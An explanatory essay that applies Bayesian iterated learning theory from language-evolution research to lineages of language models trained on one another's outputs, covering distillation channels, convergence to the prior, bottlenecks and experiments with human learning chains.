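# Does iterated learning predict what models keep and lose when they are trained on other models' outputs?

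## What passes from one model to the next?

In iterated learning, each learner learns from data that an earlier learner produced, then produces data for the next one. People pass on languages, songs, stories and social stereotypes this way. Researchers on the evolution of language developed much of the theory to explain how such systems change as people pass them on. AI developers now train many new language models partly on text that older models wrote. This looks like the same process, which raises the question of whether the theory also predicts what a series of models will keep and lose.

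Training models on other models' outputs is already common. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that the share has grown by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025. Web pages are the main source of training text, so new models are trained on some of this material whether or not their developers intend it. Developers also deliberately use a good deal of training data written by models, called synthetic data. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models and the roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic data made for their pre-training.

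Researchers disagree about how worrying it is to train models on other models' outputs. "Model collapse" usually means a progressive loss of quality or variety when models train on earlier models' outputs, though papers define it differently. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, and recovery nearly impossible. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, part of a course on how developers refine models, calls collapse an outdated worry because in practice developers mix in human writing, use several source models and filter the data heavily. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Xie and Hu's claim concerns a loop that takes in no fresh data, meaning data from outside the series of models, and Lambert argues that hardly anyone runs such a loop.

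### Predicting, sampling and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The tokens come from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which has 250,624 entries in the larger K2-Horizon models. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$p(x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

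The program's output depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. In pre-training, the weights start at random values. The training software runs the model over an enormous collection of text, checks how much probability the model gave to the actual next token at each position, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. Most of a model's knowledge and its general command of language come from pre-training. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and continues the same process on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which a checker scores the model's attempts at a task and the software adjusts the weights to favour the attempts that scored well.

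To write text, the program draws one token at random according to its probabilities, appends it, and repeats. This is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The model first computes a raw score $z_i$ for each token, and the temperature $T$ enters when the program turns scores into probabilities:

$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent at $T=1$. At $T=2$ they have about 70, 22 and 7 percent. At $T=0.5$ they have about 99, 1 and 0.01 percent, so the rarest token turns up about once in eight thousand draws instead of once in a hundred. Many systems also use nucleus sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 95 percent, and discards the rest. With that threshold, the rarest token never appears at $T=1$. Developers who sample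 this way get a finite sample from a sharpened version of the model's probabilities.

### Four channels

The simplest way for one model to shape another is through sampled text. Developers have a teacher model write answers or documents, then train a student model on them. Anyone who can query the teacher can do this. It is one form of distillation, which means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or its output probabilities. Lambert notes that the technical sense of the word involves the probabilities, while the looser everyday sense covers any training on a stronger model's text.

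In principle sampled text can carry everything in the teacher's probabilities. Write $q$ for the teacher's distribution over texts and $p$ for the student's. The quantity that ordinary training pushes down, the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

$$H(q,p)=H(q)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The student cannot affect $H(q)$, the teacher's own randomness. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $p$ is from $q$ and is zero only when they are identical. So with unlimited text, sampled without sharpening, a large enough student would become a copy of the teacher. But real training sets are finite. If the teacher completes a certain kind of sentence 100 times, an ending with a probability of one in a thousand has about a 90% chance of never appearing, and the student cannot learn from the text whether a missing ending is rare or impossible. Topics that nobody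 prompted the teacher to write about are missing too.

Soft labels avoid the sampling problem because they give the student the teacher's probabilities for all the possible outputs, whereas sampled text gives it only the output that was drawn. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced distillation in this form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and pointed out that the small probabilities hold much of the information. For example, an image classifier may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny probability of showing a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one it gives to a carrot. The ratio is a clue to how the classifier generalises.

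Their best-known experiment used handwritten digits. They removed every 3 from the student's training images and trained it on the teacher's soft labels for the other digits. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test, mostly because its bias for "3", a single number that raises or lowers the score for that answer, was far too low. Once they raised the bias, the student classified 98.6 percent of the threes correctly. It had learned about 3s from the small probabilities the teacher gave that some 2 or 8 might be a 3.

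Even so, soft labels show the teacher's probabilities only for the inputs someone chose. They also require access to those probabilities, which sellers of closed models may not provide. For language models, the teacher and student normally have to share a vocabulary as well.

Training on fixed text has another weakness, which on-policy distillation addresses. A student that has only practised continuing the teacher's sentences must, in use, continue its own. One odd word takes it into text unlike anything it trained on, where the next odd word is more likely. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe the remedy: the student writes, and the teacher guides it on what it has written. In the standard version the teacher's probabilities correct the student token by token. The usual training target turns the KL divergence around:

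$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p$ and $q$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The sum weights each token by the student's own probability, so a token that the student almost never considers adds almost nothing to the sum, even if the teacher gives it a high probability. In the most common implementation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the teacher scores only the token that the student sampled. The student therefore gets detailed feedback on what it already tends to write, but little on what it never writes. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models whose developers use this method, mostly to combine several specialist versions of one model into a single generalist.

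Finally, developers can copy weights, either by starting the new model from the old one's weights or by merging the weights of several models. A straight copy transmits everything, including abilities and quirks that nobody has tested for. Losses come later, when further training overwrites what was copied. This also happened during the development of a single model, GLM-5, and Hugging Face reports that its developers used an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) as a teacher to restore what later training had eroded.

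Copied weights are the less common kind of link, at least among those that developers disclose. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) traced the ancestry of four openly documented releases through up to eight steps. They found 350 links in which an upstream model or dataset helped to generate, filter or otherwise process training data, compared with 28 through weights. Some of those upstream models wrote none of the text but selected which texts entered the next training set.

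### The learner's loop and the model's loop

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett ran chains of human learners as early as 1932. He gave a person a story or picture to study, asked them to reproduce it from memory, and gave the result to the next person to study. In the late 1990s Simon Kirby and others used the same design to study language, first in computer simulations and later with people who learned miniature invented languages. In all these studies, a learner observes some data, forms an internal system that accounts for them, and uses that system to produce new data, and the next learner gets only the new data.

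The learners can be simple neural networks. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment with 300 generations of ten networks each, in which every child network learned the meaning of a quantifier, a word like "some" or "most", from a parent network. The children's errors tended towards meanings that such networks learn easily. Much of the theory concerns this bias, and its central result is that, under certain conditions, a chain of learners drifts towards whatever the learners favoured to begin with.

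In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) apply the scheme to large language models. The correspondence is as follows, with a few additions.

| Chain of human learners | Lineage of models |
|---|---|
| One learner | One model, or generation |
| The speech or behaviour a learner observes | The training text |
| The prior: what the learner favours before seeing any data | Architecture, training method and starting weights |
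| The bottleneck: how little of the system each learner gets to observe | The number of texts, and how far low temperature narrows them |
| Speaking to the next learner | Sampling text |
| The need to be understood | A filter that keeps only texts that work for some task |

In their experiment, each generation wrote 50,000 short passages, which were used to train the next. Every generation was fine-tuned from the same base model, so only text passed from one generation to the next. This makes it a restart lineage. In an inherit lineage, each generation continues training from the previous generation's weights, so both text and weights are passed on. Guo and colleagues call the correspondence structural and do not claim a mathematical equivalence.

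That caution seems right, because the table leaves out some large differences. A newborn child has no language, but every generation in a restart lineage starts from a base model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so its "prior" includes English. The other channels fit the human case worse than sampled text does. Parents correct their children's sentences, which is loosely like on-policy distillation, but children don't hear the probabilities of all the words a parent could have said instead, and they don't start life with a copy of a parent's brain. Real models also have many parents. *Model Maps* (2026) notes that OLMo 3, an open model, did some of its pre-training on text from its predecessor, OLMo 2, which is about as close to a textbook lineage as real models get. But Adhikesaven and colleagues linked OLMo 3 to 90 models from outside the institute that built it and only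 13 from inside.

### Facts, skills, variety and traits

"What a lineage keeps" could mean facts, skills, linguistic variety or behavioural traits. A fact, such as the year of a treaty, is an association that the model must have stored because it can't be derived from anything else the model has learned. A skill, such as long division, is a procedure that works on cases that were not in the model's training data. Linguistic variety is the range of words, constructions and styles across many outputs, so it can't be seen in a single output. A behavioural trait is a persistent tendency, such as refusing certain requests, flattering the user or mentioning cats.

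A single round of distillation can pass on a skill but few facts. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, measured both in an artificial world. The facts were tables of random digits, which a model can only memorise. The skill was working through calculations that branch and rejoin, and the students could previously handle only straight sequences. After on-policy distillation from a teacher with the extra skill, students solved 79 percent of problems with branching patterns they had never seen, against under 1 percent for a control group. After distillation from a teacher with extra facts, they answered 13 percent of questions about those facts. Much of the gap closed when Tang and Yang switched the KL divergence back to the direction that weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities. This fits the arithmetic above, because a student gives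 almost no probability to a fact it has never seen, so the usual target does little to teach it. On real benchmarks, on-policy distillation raised mathematics scores by about six points but left factual recall unchanged, which a developer who checked only mathematics would have missed.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, gives the general form of the problem. Developers usually report that the student's score on some main test, $m(S)$, is close to the teacher's, $m(T)$. Readers then assume that other capabilities $c$ came through as well, but

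$$m(S)\approx m(T)\;\not\Rightarrow\;c(S)\approx c(T).$$

Training and testing constrain only observed behaviour. Wang cites a study of distilled programming models that found students differed from their teachers in up to 62 percent of behaviours. Accuracy tests had missed these differences.

Variety is probably the easiest of these to lose without noticing. In the earlier example, the teacher gave three tokens probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent. If a student ends up with about 99, 1 and 0.01 percent, it gets the same score as the teacher on any test that uses only the model's most probable answer. Detecting the difference requires counting over many outputs. Guo and colleagues, for instance, sort sentences into 50 types of construction and compute the entropy $-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the share of type $c$. The entropy is about 5.6 bits when all 50 types are equally common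 and zero when only one is left.

Traits can be even harder to spot, since the text that carries them may be unrelated to them. In experiments on this effect, called subliminal learning, researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, have it write only sequences of numbers, and train a student on them. The student sometimes shows a preference for cats too, even though a person reading the numbers would find no sign of one. Xie and Hu report that the effect was absent when teacher and student came from different base models, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) ties it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses relatively little compute, so the effect may occur under fewer conditions than it first seemed.

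## What does iterated learning theory predict for a chain of learners?

The mathematical theory of iterated learning describes how hypotheses change as they pass down a chain of learners. A hypothesis is whatever a learner learns from its data, so the theory treats facts, skills, variety and traits alike. The standard treatment is *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, by the psychologists Griffiths and Kalish (2007). Their examples are languages, but they expected the result to hold for legends, religious concepts and social norms as well.

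### From one learner to the next

Each learner receives some data $d$, such as a set of sentences, and settles on a hypothesis $h$ about the language behind them. Before seeing any data, the learner gives every hypothesis a probability $P(h)$, the prior. The likelihood $P(d\mid h)$ is the probability that a speaker of language $h$ would produce exactly these data. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis once the data are in:

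$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)},\qquad P(d)=\sum_h P(d\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Suppose a learner is choosing between two languages, $L_1$ and $L_2$, and its prior gives $L_1$ a probability of 75 percent. The learner hears one utterance, which a speaker of $L_2$ would produce 90 percent of the time and a speaker of $L_1$ only 10 percent of the time. Multiplying each language's prior by the probability of the utterance gives $0.1\times0.75=0.075$ for $L_1$ and $0.9\times0.25=0.225$ for $L_2$, so the probability of $L_1$ falls to 25 percent. If the prior for $L_1$ had been 99 percent, it would have fallen only to 92 percent. Griffiths and Kalish therefore suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis. The prior need not be inborn or specific to language, and they explicitly allow for learners that are neural networks.

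Griffiths and Kalish first consider a sampler, a learner that chooses a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior probability. In this example, a sampler would adopt $L_1$ one time in four. The sampler then produces new data from the hypothesis it chose, and the next learner sees only those data.

To find the chance that a speaker of language $j$ is followed by a speaker of language $i$, take every data set the first could produce, multiply its probability by the chance that a learner who saw it would adopt $i$, and add up the results:

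$$Q_{ij}=\sum_d P(h_n=i\mid d)\;P(d\mid h_{n-1}=j)$$

The data no longer appear, which leaves a table of probabilities for moving from each hypothesis to every other. The next hypothesis depends only on the current one, so the sequence is a Markov chain. Much of what the theory predicts follows from known results about Markov chains.

### A chain with two languages

Let 5 percent of learners taught by a speaker of $L_1$ end up speaking $L_2$, and let 15 percent of learners taught by a speaker of $L_2$ end up speaking $L_1$. If $x_n$ is the probability that learner $n$ speaks $L_1$, then

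$$x_n=0.95\,x_{n-1}+0.15\,(1-x_{n-1})=0.15+0.8\,x_{n-1}$$

This leaves $x$ unchanged only at $x=0.75$, which is $0.15/(0.15+0.05)$. Subtracting 0.75 from both sides gives the behaviour everywhere else:

$$x_n-0.75=0.8^n\,(x_0-0.75)$$

Each generation removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the chain's long-run probabilities. The factor 0.8 is the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities (the first is always 1), and with two languages it equals one minus the sum of the two error rates. The influence of the starting language halves about every three generations, since $0.8^3$ is about 0.51. After three generations, the chance that a learner speaks $L_1$ is 88 percent if the chain began with $L_1$ and 37 percent if it began with $L_2$. After ten generations the chances are 78 and 67 percent, and after twenty they differ by about one percentage point.

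The 75 percent is the share of generations that speak $L_1$ in the long run. An individual chain never settles on one language. In this example, a chain stays with $L_1$ for 20 generations on average, switches to $L_2$ for about seven, and switches back. This long-run pattern is called the stationary distribution. Kirby notes in *Simulating Language*, a set of lecture slides, that languages keep changing after a chain reaches this distribution, but the probability of finding any given language stays the same.

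### Why samplers end at the prior

In the two-language chain the error rates came from nowhere. When the learners are samplers, Bayes' rule determines the error rates, and the long-run pattern turns out to be the prior itself. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that in some generation the probability of each hypothesis $j$ happens to equal its prior probability $P(j)$. Then the probability of hypothesis $i$ in the next generation is

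$$\sum_j\sum_d P(i\mid d)\,P(d\mid j)\,P(j)=\sum_d P(i\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid i)\,P(i)=P(i)$$

The first step sums over $j$, which turns $P(d\mid j)P(j)$ into $P(d)$. The second is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by $P(d)$. The last holds because the probabilities of all possible data sets, given one language, add up to 1. So once the chain matches the prior, it continues to match it. By a general theorem about Markov chains, if every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not move in a fixed cycle, there is only one stationary distribution, and the chain approaches it from any starting point.

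This result holds even though every learner in the chain behaves rationally and learns from real evidence. Griffiths and Kalish explain that the first learner's data enter the chain once, while the prior influences every generation. Eventually the chain loses everything the first generation knew, except what the learners would have favoured anyway.

The amount of data each learner receives appears nowhere in the result. It affects only how long the chain takes. With two languages this can be made exact. If $\alpha$ is the prior probability of $L_1$, the two error rates are

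$$P(L_2\to L_1)=\alpha c,\qquad P(L_1\to L_2)=(1-\alpha)\,c,\qquad c=\sum_d\frac{P(d\mid L_1)\,P(d\mid L_2)}{P(d)}$$

The number $c$ measures how easily data from one language could pass for data from the other. It is 1 if speakers of both languages produce the same data and 0 if their data never overlap. The earlier error rates of 5 and 15 percent are what samplers would produce with $\alpha=0.75$ and $c=0.2$. More data make the languages easier to tell apart, so $c$ shrinks, but it shrinks equally in both error rates and cancels out of the long-run share, $\alpha c/(\alpha c+(1-\alpha)c)=\alpha$. The second eigenvalue is $1-c$, so only the speed changes. Here are the results for a prior of 75 percent when each utterance points to the wrong language 10 percent of the time:

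| Utterances each learner hears | Long-run share of $L_1$ | Second eigenvalue | Generations for the start's influence to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.571 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.879 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.963 | 18 |
| 10 | 75% | 0.998 | 308 |

A tenfold increase in data slows the loss about 250-fold. With ten utterances per learner, anyone who watched the chain for 20 generations would probably conclude that transmission was nearly perfect. Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in simulations with 260 miniature languages, some of them compositional. When learners saw more data, the chain kept the same language for longer, but over 10,000 generations the frequency of each kind of language matched the prior no matter how much data learners saw.

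### Learners who pick the most probable hypothesis

The result puzzled researchers whose simulations of language evolution had contradicted it. In those simulations, according to the review *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014), weak biases in the learners grew into strong patterns in the language, and the width of the bottleneck mattered a great deal. The results differed because of how learners choose a hypothesis. Many of the simulated learners were closer to maximizers, which always adopt the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

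The difference is easiest to see when the data are uninformative. Suppose the two languages agree about half of all objects, so that an utterance about one of those objects gives no clue to which language the speaker uses. A sampler with a prior of 51 percent for $L_1$ then picks $L_1$ 51 percent of the time. A maximizer picks it every time. If $s$ is the share of objects on which the languages agree and $\varepsilon$ is the rate of errors in speaking, a chain of maximizers who each hear one utterance speaks $L_1$ in the long run with probability

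$$\frac{s+(1-s)\,\varepsilon}{s+2(1-s)\,\varepsilon}$$

With $s=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this is about 95 percent. Griffiths and Kalish derive the formula for any prior above 50 percent and below $1-\varepsilon$. The prior does not appear in it, so a chain of learners who prefer $L_1$ by 51 to 49 reaches the same percentage as a chain of learners who prefer it by 94 to 6.

Mike Dowman, Simon Kirby and Griffiths extended the analysis to a richer set of languages in 2007. Their earlier conference paper on the same model, *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, reports results for languages with four meanings, each of which follows one of four patterns, as verbs might. A language is fully regular if all four meanings follow the same pattern. The learners' prior favoured regularity only slightly, making any one fully regular language about 1.7 times as probable as any one fully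 irregular one. Only four of the 256 possible languages are fully regular, so together they had about 2 percent of the prior probability. A chain of samplers would therefore speak one of them about 2 percent of the time. Chains of maximizers did so 58 percent of the time when each learner saw ten examples, 70 percent with six, and 84 percent with three.

For maximizers, the bottleneck affects which languages the chain ends up with, as well as how quickly it gets there. With fewer examples, learners have to guess more of the language, and maximizers all guess the same way. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, sums up the 2007 result by saying that a bias has to exist, but its strength makes no difference to the languages that emerge. A strong pattern at the end of such a chain therefore doesn't show that the learners had a strong preference.

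The way language models are trained suggests that they are maximizers. Training ends with one set of weights, and Griffiths and Kalish point out that the usual training of neural networks can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. But a language model does not have to commit to one variant. If its training text uses one spelling 60 percent of the time, it can learn to do the same. Developers "sample" text from every model, but a sampler in this theory is a learner that draws its hypothesis at random before producing any text.

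Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, analyse a learner of this sort, and it may be the closest analogue to a language model in the theory. The learner hears two competing words for an object $N$ times in total, with $x$ of those uses being the first word, and always adopts the estimate

$$\hat\theta=\frac{x+\alpha/2}{N+\alpha}$$

for the first word's share. Here $\alpha$ sets the prior. When it is below 2, the learner expects one of the two words to dominate. The learner then produces $N$ new uses at random from its estimate. Reali and Griffiths note that this chain is mathematically the same as the Wright–Fisher model, which biologists use for random changes in gene frequencies in a population of limited size. If $\alpha$ is zero, what remains is neutral drift: the shares wander by chance until one word disappears, and it cannot come back.

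The result of this chain, too, differs from the prior and depends on the amount of data, but the chain doesn't always exaggerate the prior. With ten uses per generation, it ends up with one dominant word only if $\alpha$ is below about 1.1, so learners whose mild expectation of dominance puts $\alpha$ at 1.5 would mostly keep both words in use. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect the size of the training set to affect what a chain of language models ends up with, but it doesn't give a general rule about the direction of the effect.

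### What the theorem assumes

Convergence to the prior depends on conditions that Griffiths and Kalish mostly spell out, and real lineages of models break several of them.

- **The same prior in every generation.** A restart lineage satisfies this condition, but an inherit lineage does not. Nor do chains that mix learners with unlike priors, in which the stronger biases tend to win, according to work cited in *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*.
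- **No outside data.** Each learner sees only what the previous learner produced. Fresh data would give the learners evidence about something other than their predecessor.
- **No selection.** Every learner's output goes on to the next learner, whether or not it is any good. A filter breaks this condition, and Griffiths and Kalish warn that selection could easily upset their results.
- **No state that cannot be left.** If neither of two languages ever produces data that could come from the other, $c$ is zero and the first learner's language lasts forever. If there are several such traps, the starting point influences which one the chain falls into.

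The proof also requires each learner to know how its teacher produces data, because the likelihood in Bayes' rule must be the true one. This condition matters more for models than for people. Training a student on text sampled at low temperature violates it, because the training treats the text as a fair sample of the teacher's probabilities when it comes from a sharpened version of them. The proof does not cover a chain of such students, even if each one is an ideal sampler.

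The theorem also assumes that each learner has a single teacher. Griffiths and Kalish extend it to very large populations, but each learner is still taught by one randomly chosen member. In *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, Smith (2009) let each utterance come from a different teacher. The learners were samplers with a prior of 60 percent for one of two languages, and each heard three utterances with a 5 percent error rate. With a single teacher per learner, 60 percent of the population ended up speaking the favoured language, as the theorem predicts. With several teachers and an initially even split, 98 percent did. If less than about 45 percent of the population spoke the favoured language at the start, the other language took over.

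Smith's learners had to pick one language even when their data came from speakers of both. They picked the more common one disproportionately often, so its lead kept growing. The effect may be weaker in language models, which can represent a mixture. Smith also suggests that the original result might hold again if learners realised they were hearing several people. Even so, the starting point can have a permanent effect when learners have more than one teacher, and models trained on web text learn from a great many people.

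### Tests on people and birds

Kalish, Griffiths and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky tested the theory in 2007 on 288 students, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and tried to predict the height of a matching vertical bar. In 50 training trials, the computer showed the correct height after each attempt. The student then completed 50 test trials without feedback, half of them with new bar lengths, and those answers became the "correct" heights for the next student. Earlier research had shown that people most easily learn relationships in which one quantity rises in a straight line with the other, so the theory predicted that the chains would drift toward that kind of relationship.

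The first students in the chains learned one of four relationships: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve, or heights paired with lengths at random. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had arrived at a rising line and three at a falling line, while one had not settled. All eight chains that started with a falling line passed it on for at least one generation, so students could learn it, but most lost it within nine generations.

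This is good evidence that the starting point of a human chain loses its influence and that the chain moves towards what the learners favour, but it does not show that chains converge to the prior in the exact sense of the theorem. A rising line in 28 of 32 chains could mean that students are samplers who strongly favour rising lines, or maximizers who favour them weakly. The chains were also too short and too few to measure the long-run frequencies with any precision.

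Reali and Griffiths ran similar experiments with competing words for the same object. A single generation of participants showed no visible preference for using one word consistently, but the preference was clear after a few generations. Their model predicts this. A learner who hears a word seven times out of ten estimates its share at 70 percent if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and at 67 percent if $\alpha$ is 2, a difference that is hard to detect in one person but accumulates along a chain. The pattern also appears in zebra finches. Kirby and colleagues describe an experiment in which an abnormal song, passed from tutor to pupil, quickly reverted to something like the species' normal song.

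### Three predictions for models

The theory implies that a lineage should first lose whatever rarely appears in the training text and the prior does not supply. Dowman and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their model that has eight meanings, the most common of which came up eight times as often as the rarest. Most forms became regular whatever their frequency, but the common meanings kept irregular forms more often than the rare ones did. Similarly, the ten most common English verbs all have irregular past tenses. The difference arises because a learner falls back on the prior when a form is missing from its sample. In a sample of ten examples, the most common meaning has a 1 percent chance of not appearing, while the rarest has a 62 percent chance. For language models, this suggests that rarely mentioned facts should disappear before frequently mentioned ones, and that a rare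 exception to a rule should disappear before the rule does. In a restart lineage, the base model is part of the prior, so what it had already learned should outlast anything that only the first generation's fine-tuning supplied.

Lineages with a narrower bottleneck, meaning fewer texts passed on per generation, should change faster. In every lineage, the distance from the final state should eventually shrink by a roughly constant factor per generation. Comparing narrow and wide lineages would help to show what kind of learner a model is. If models behave like samplers, both lineages should end in the same state, with the wide one arriving later. If they behave like maximizers, or like the learners in Reali and Griffiths's model, the final states should differ. However, a wide lineage may hardly change during an experiment. In the two-language example, passing on just ten utterances per generation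 gave a half-life of 308 generations, and the lineages of Guo and colleagues passed on 50,000 passages each time. The comparison is loose because real texts overlap far more than those utterances do, but a lineage that looks stable over ten generations might still be changing slowly.

Finally, lineages that start from different data should end up alike, provided they share a base model and receive nothing from outside. This is the theory's most distinctive prediction. Simple copying with errors would also lose rare items, and would also go faster through a narrow bottleneck, but it would make lineages drift apart at random. A good test would start several restart lineages from very different training sets, run several copies of each, and check whether the differences between lineages with different starting sets shrink to the size of the differences between copies. If they stopped shrinking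 well before that, the most likely explanation within the theory would be that the lineages were trapped, for example because a word or fact had vanished from the text and no later model could recover it.

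## When does a narrow channel create structure instead of destroying it?

For samplers, a narrow bottleneck only makes a chain's starting point stop influencing it sooner. But in the computer simulations that preceded the Bayesian theory, the bottleneck helped create structure. Chains of simulated learners that began with random words often developed something like a grammar, mostly when each learner saw too little of the language to memorise it.

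### What a learner can rebuild from a sample

*Language as an evolutionary system* (Brighton, Smith and Kirby, 2005) gives two toy languages. Each has words for four meanings, which we can take to be two shapes in two colours. The words of the first language are *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*, where the first letter stands for the shape and the second for the colour. This language is compositional, which means that the form of an expression is built systematically from the parts of its meaning. The second language is what linguists call holistic. Its words are *ppld*, *esox*, *q* and *dr*, and no part of any word stands for anything. Someone who knows three words of the compositional language can work out the fourth, but knowing *ppld*, *esox* and *q* doesn't help them guess *dr*.

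*Iterated Learning* (Smith, Kirby and Brighton, 2003) quantified this difference. In a simple version of the calculation, there are 100 meanings, made up of ten shapes in ten colours, and a learner hears the words for 100 objects picked at random. Some objects come up more than once, and the chance that a particular one never comes up is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent, so the learner hears about 63 of the 100 words. If the language is holistic, the other 37 are lost and the learner has to make up replacements. About ten of the original words are left after five generations, and about one after ten.

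If the language is compositional, the learner needs only 20 pieces, one for each shape and one for each colour. The chance that a particular colour never comes up is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. A chain would lose a piece about once in 1,900 generations.

More generally, let each meaning have $F$ features with $V$ possible values each, and let the learner hear $R$ words, with every meaning equally likely each time. The expected share of the language that the learner can reproduce is

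$$\text{holistic: }\;1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V^F}\right)^{R}\qquad\qquad\text{compositional: }\;\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{V}\right)^{R}\right]^{F}$$

For the 100 coloured shapes, this gives:

| Words the learner hears | Holistic words reproduced | Compositional words reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 42 |
| 20 | 18 | 77 |
| 100 | 63 | 100 |
| 300 | 95 | 100 |

A compositional language has its largest advantage when the bottleneck is narrow but not extremely narrow. With 300 words, learners acquire almost all of a language whether or not it is compositional, and with one word they acquire almost none of it. Kirby reports a similar limit in the simulations, where compositionality evolved faster as learners saw less data, but only up to a point.

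The calculation assumes that learners generalise as well as possible and that meanings share parts. Smith and colleagues found that the advantage disappears if there are so many possible features that few objects have any in common. Many facts also have little in common with one another, which is one reason to expect them to pass through a bottleneck less easily than skills.

### From random words to a grammar

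The calculation explains why a compositional language would last once it existed, but not how one could develop from random words. Kirby had simulated how regular and irregular forms emerge in 2001, and Smith and colleagues used the same approach with chains of small neural networks. Their objects had three features with five possible values each. During learning, the program strengthened the link between a piece of meaning and a piece of a word when the two occurred together, and weakened it when only one did. To measure compositionality, they calculated how strongly the similarity between objects correlated with the similarity between their words. The correlation is about 0 for random words and 1 for a perfectly compositional language.

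When each network saw the previous network's word for every object, most of the 1,000 chains settled on a holistic language. When each network saw the words for only 40 percent of the objects, highly compositional languages were common after 50 generations, especially if the objects shared many features. The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the published results without a bottleneck come from simulated worlds with few objects and those with a bottleneck come from worlds with many. But the counting argument also suggests that a bottleneck favors compositional languages.

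The change starts by accident. Suppose the words for two red objects both happen to contain *ki*. A learner who has never heard the word for a third red object may put *ki* in that one too, and the next learner may then hear three examples of the pattern instead of two. Learners who hear every word never have to guess, so such patterns spread much less easily.

### When people are the learners

Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tried the same thing with 80 students. They told the students they were learning an alien language with words for 27 pictures, each showing a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. The first student in each chain learned random words of two to four syllables. Every student studied the words for 14 of the pictures, then typed a word for each of the 27. A random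 selection of those answers became the next student's lesson. Many students didn't notice that the test included pictures they hadn't studied, and none guessed that their answers would go to someone else.

Each of the four chains had ten students. Between the start and the end of a chain, the average mismatch between one student's words and the previous student's fell by 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Late in some chains, students reproduced all 27 answers perfectly after studying only 14, which memory alone can't explain. But the languages had lost most of their words rather than become compositional. Each chain started with 27 words, and by the tenth generation the four chains had 2, 4, 5 and 4.

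The words that remained followed rules. In one chain, *tuge* came to mean anything moving horizontally and *poi* anything spiralling, while bouncing objects had different words for different shapes. Students could apply these rules to pictures they had never studied. The narrow bottleneck that created this structure also destroyed information, since all four chains stopped distinguishing colours.

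The researchers then ran four more chains with one change. If a student had used the same word for several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those pictures in the next student's lesson. This filter stood in for the need to be understood. The languages again became easier to learn, with the mismatch falling by 0.43, but they kept between 12 and 23 words. Some became compositional. According to Kirby and colleagues, words in the tenth generation of one chain had a part for colour (*ne-* for black, *la-* for blue), a part for shape (*-ho-* for circle, *-ki-* for triangle) and a part for motion (*-plo* for bouncing, *-pilu* for spiralling). A bouncing black circle was *nehoplo*.

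Four chains is a small sample. Beckner, Pierrehumbert and Hay (2017), in *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task*, reanalysed the data and found that compositionality rose and then seemed to fall again, which they attributed to chance in such a small dataset. The difference in the number of words is much more convincing, because the chain that kept the fewest words with the filter still had more than twice as many as the chain that kept the most without it.

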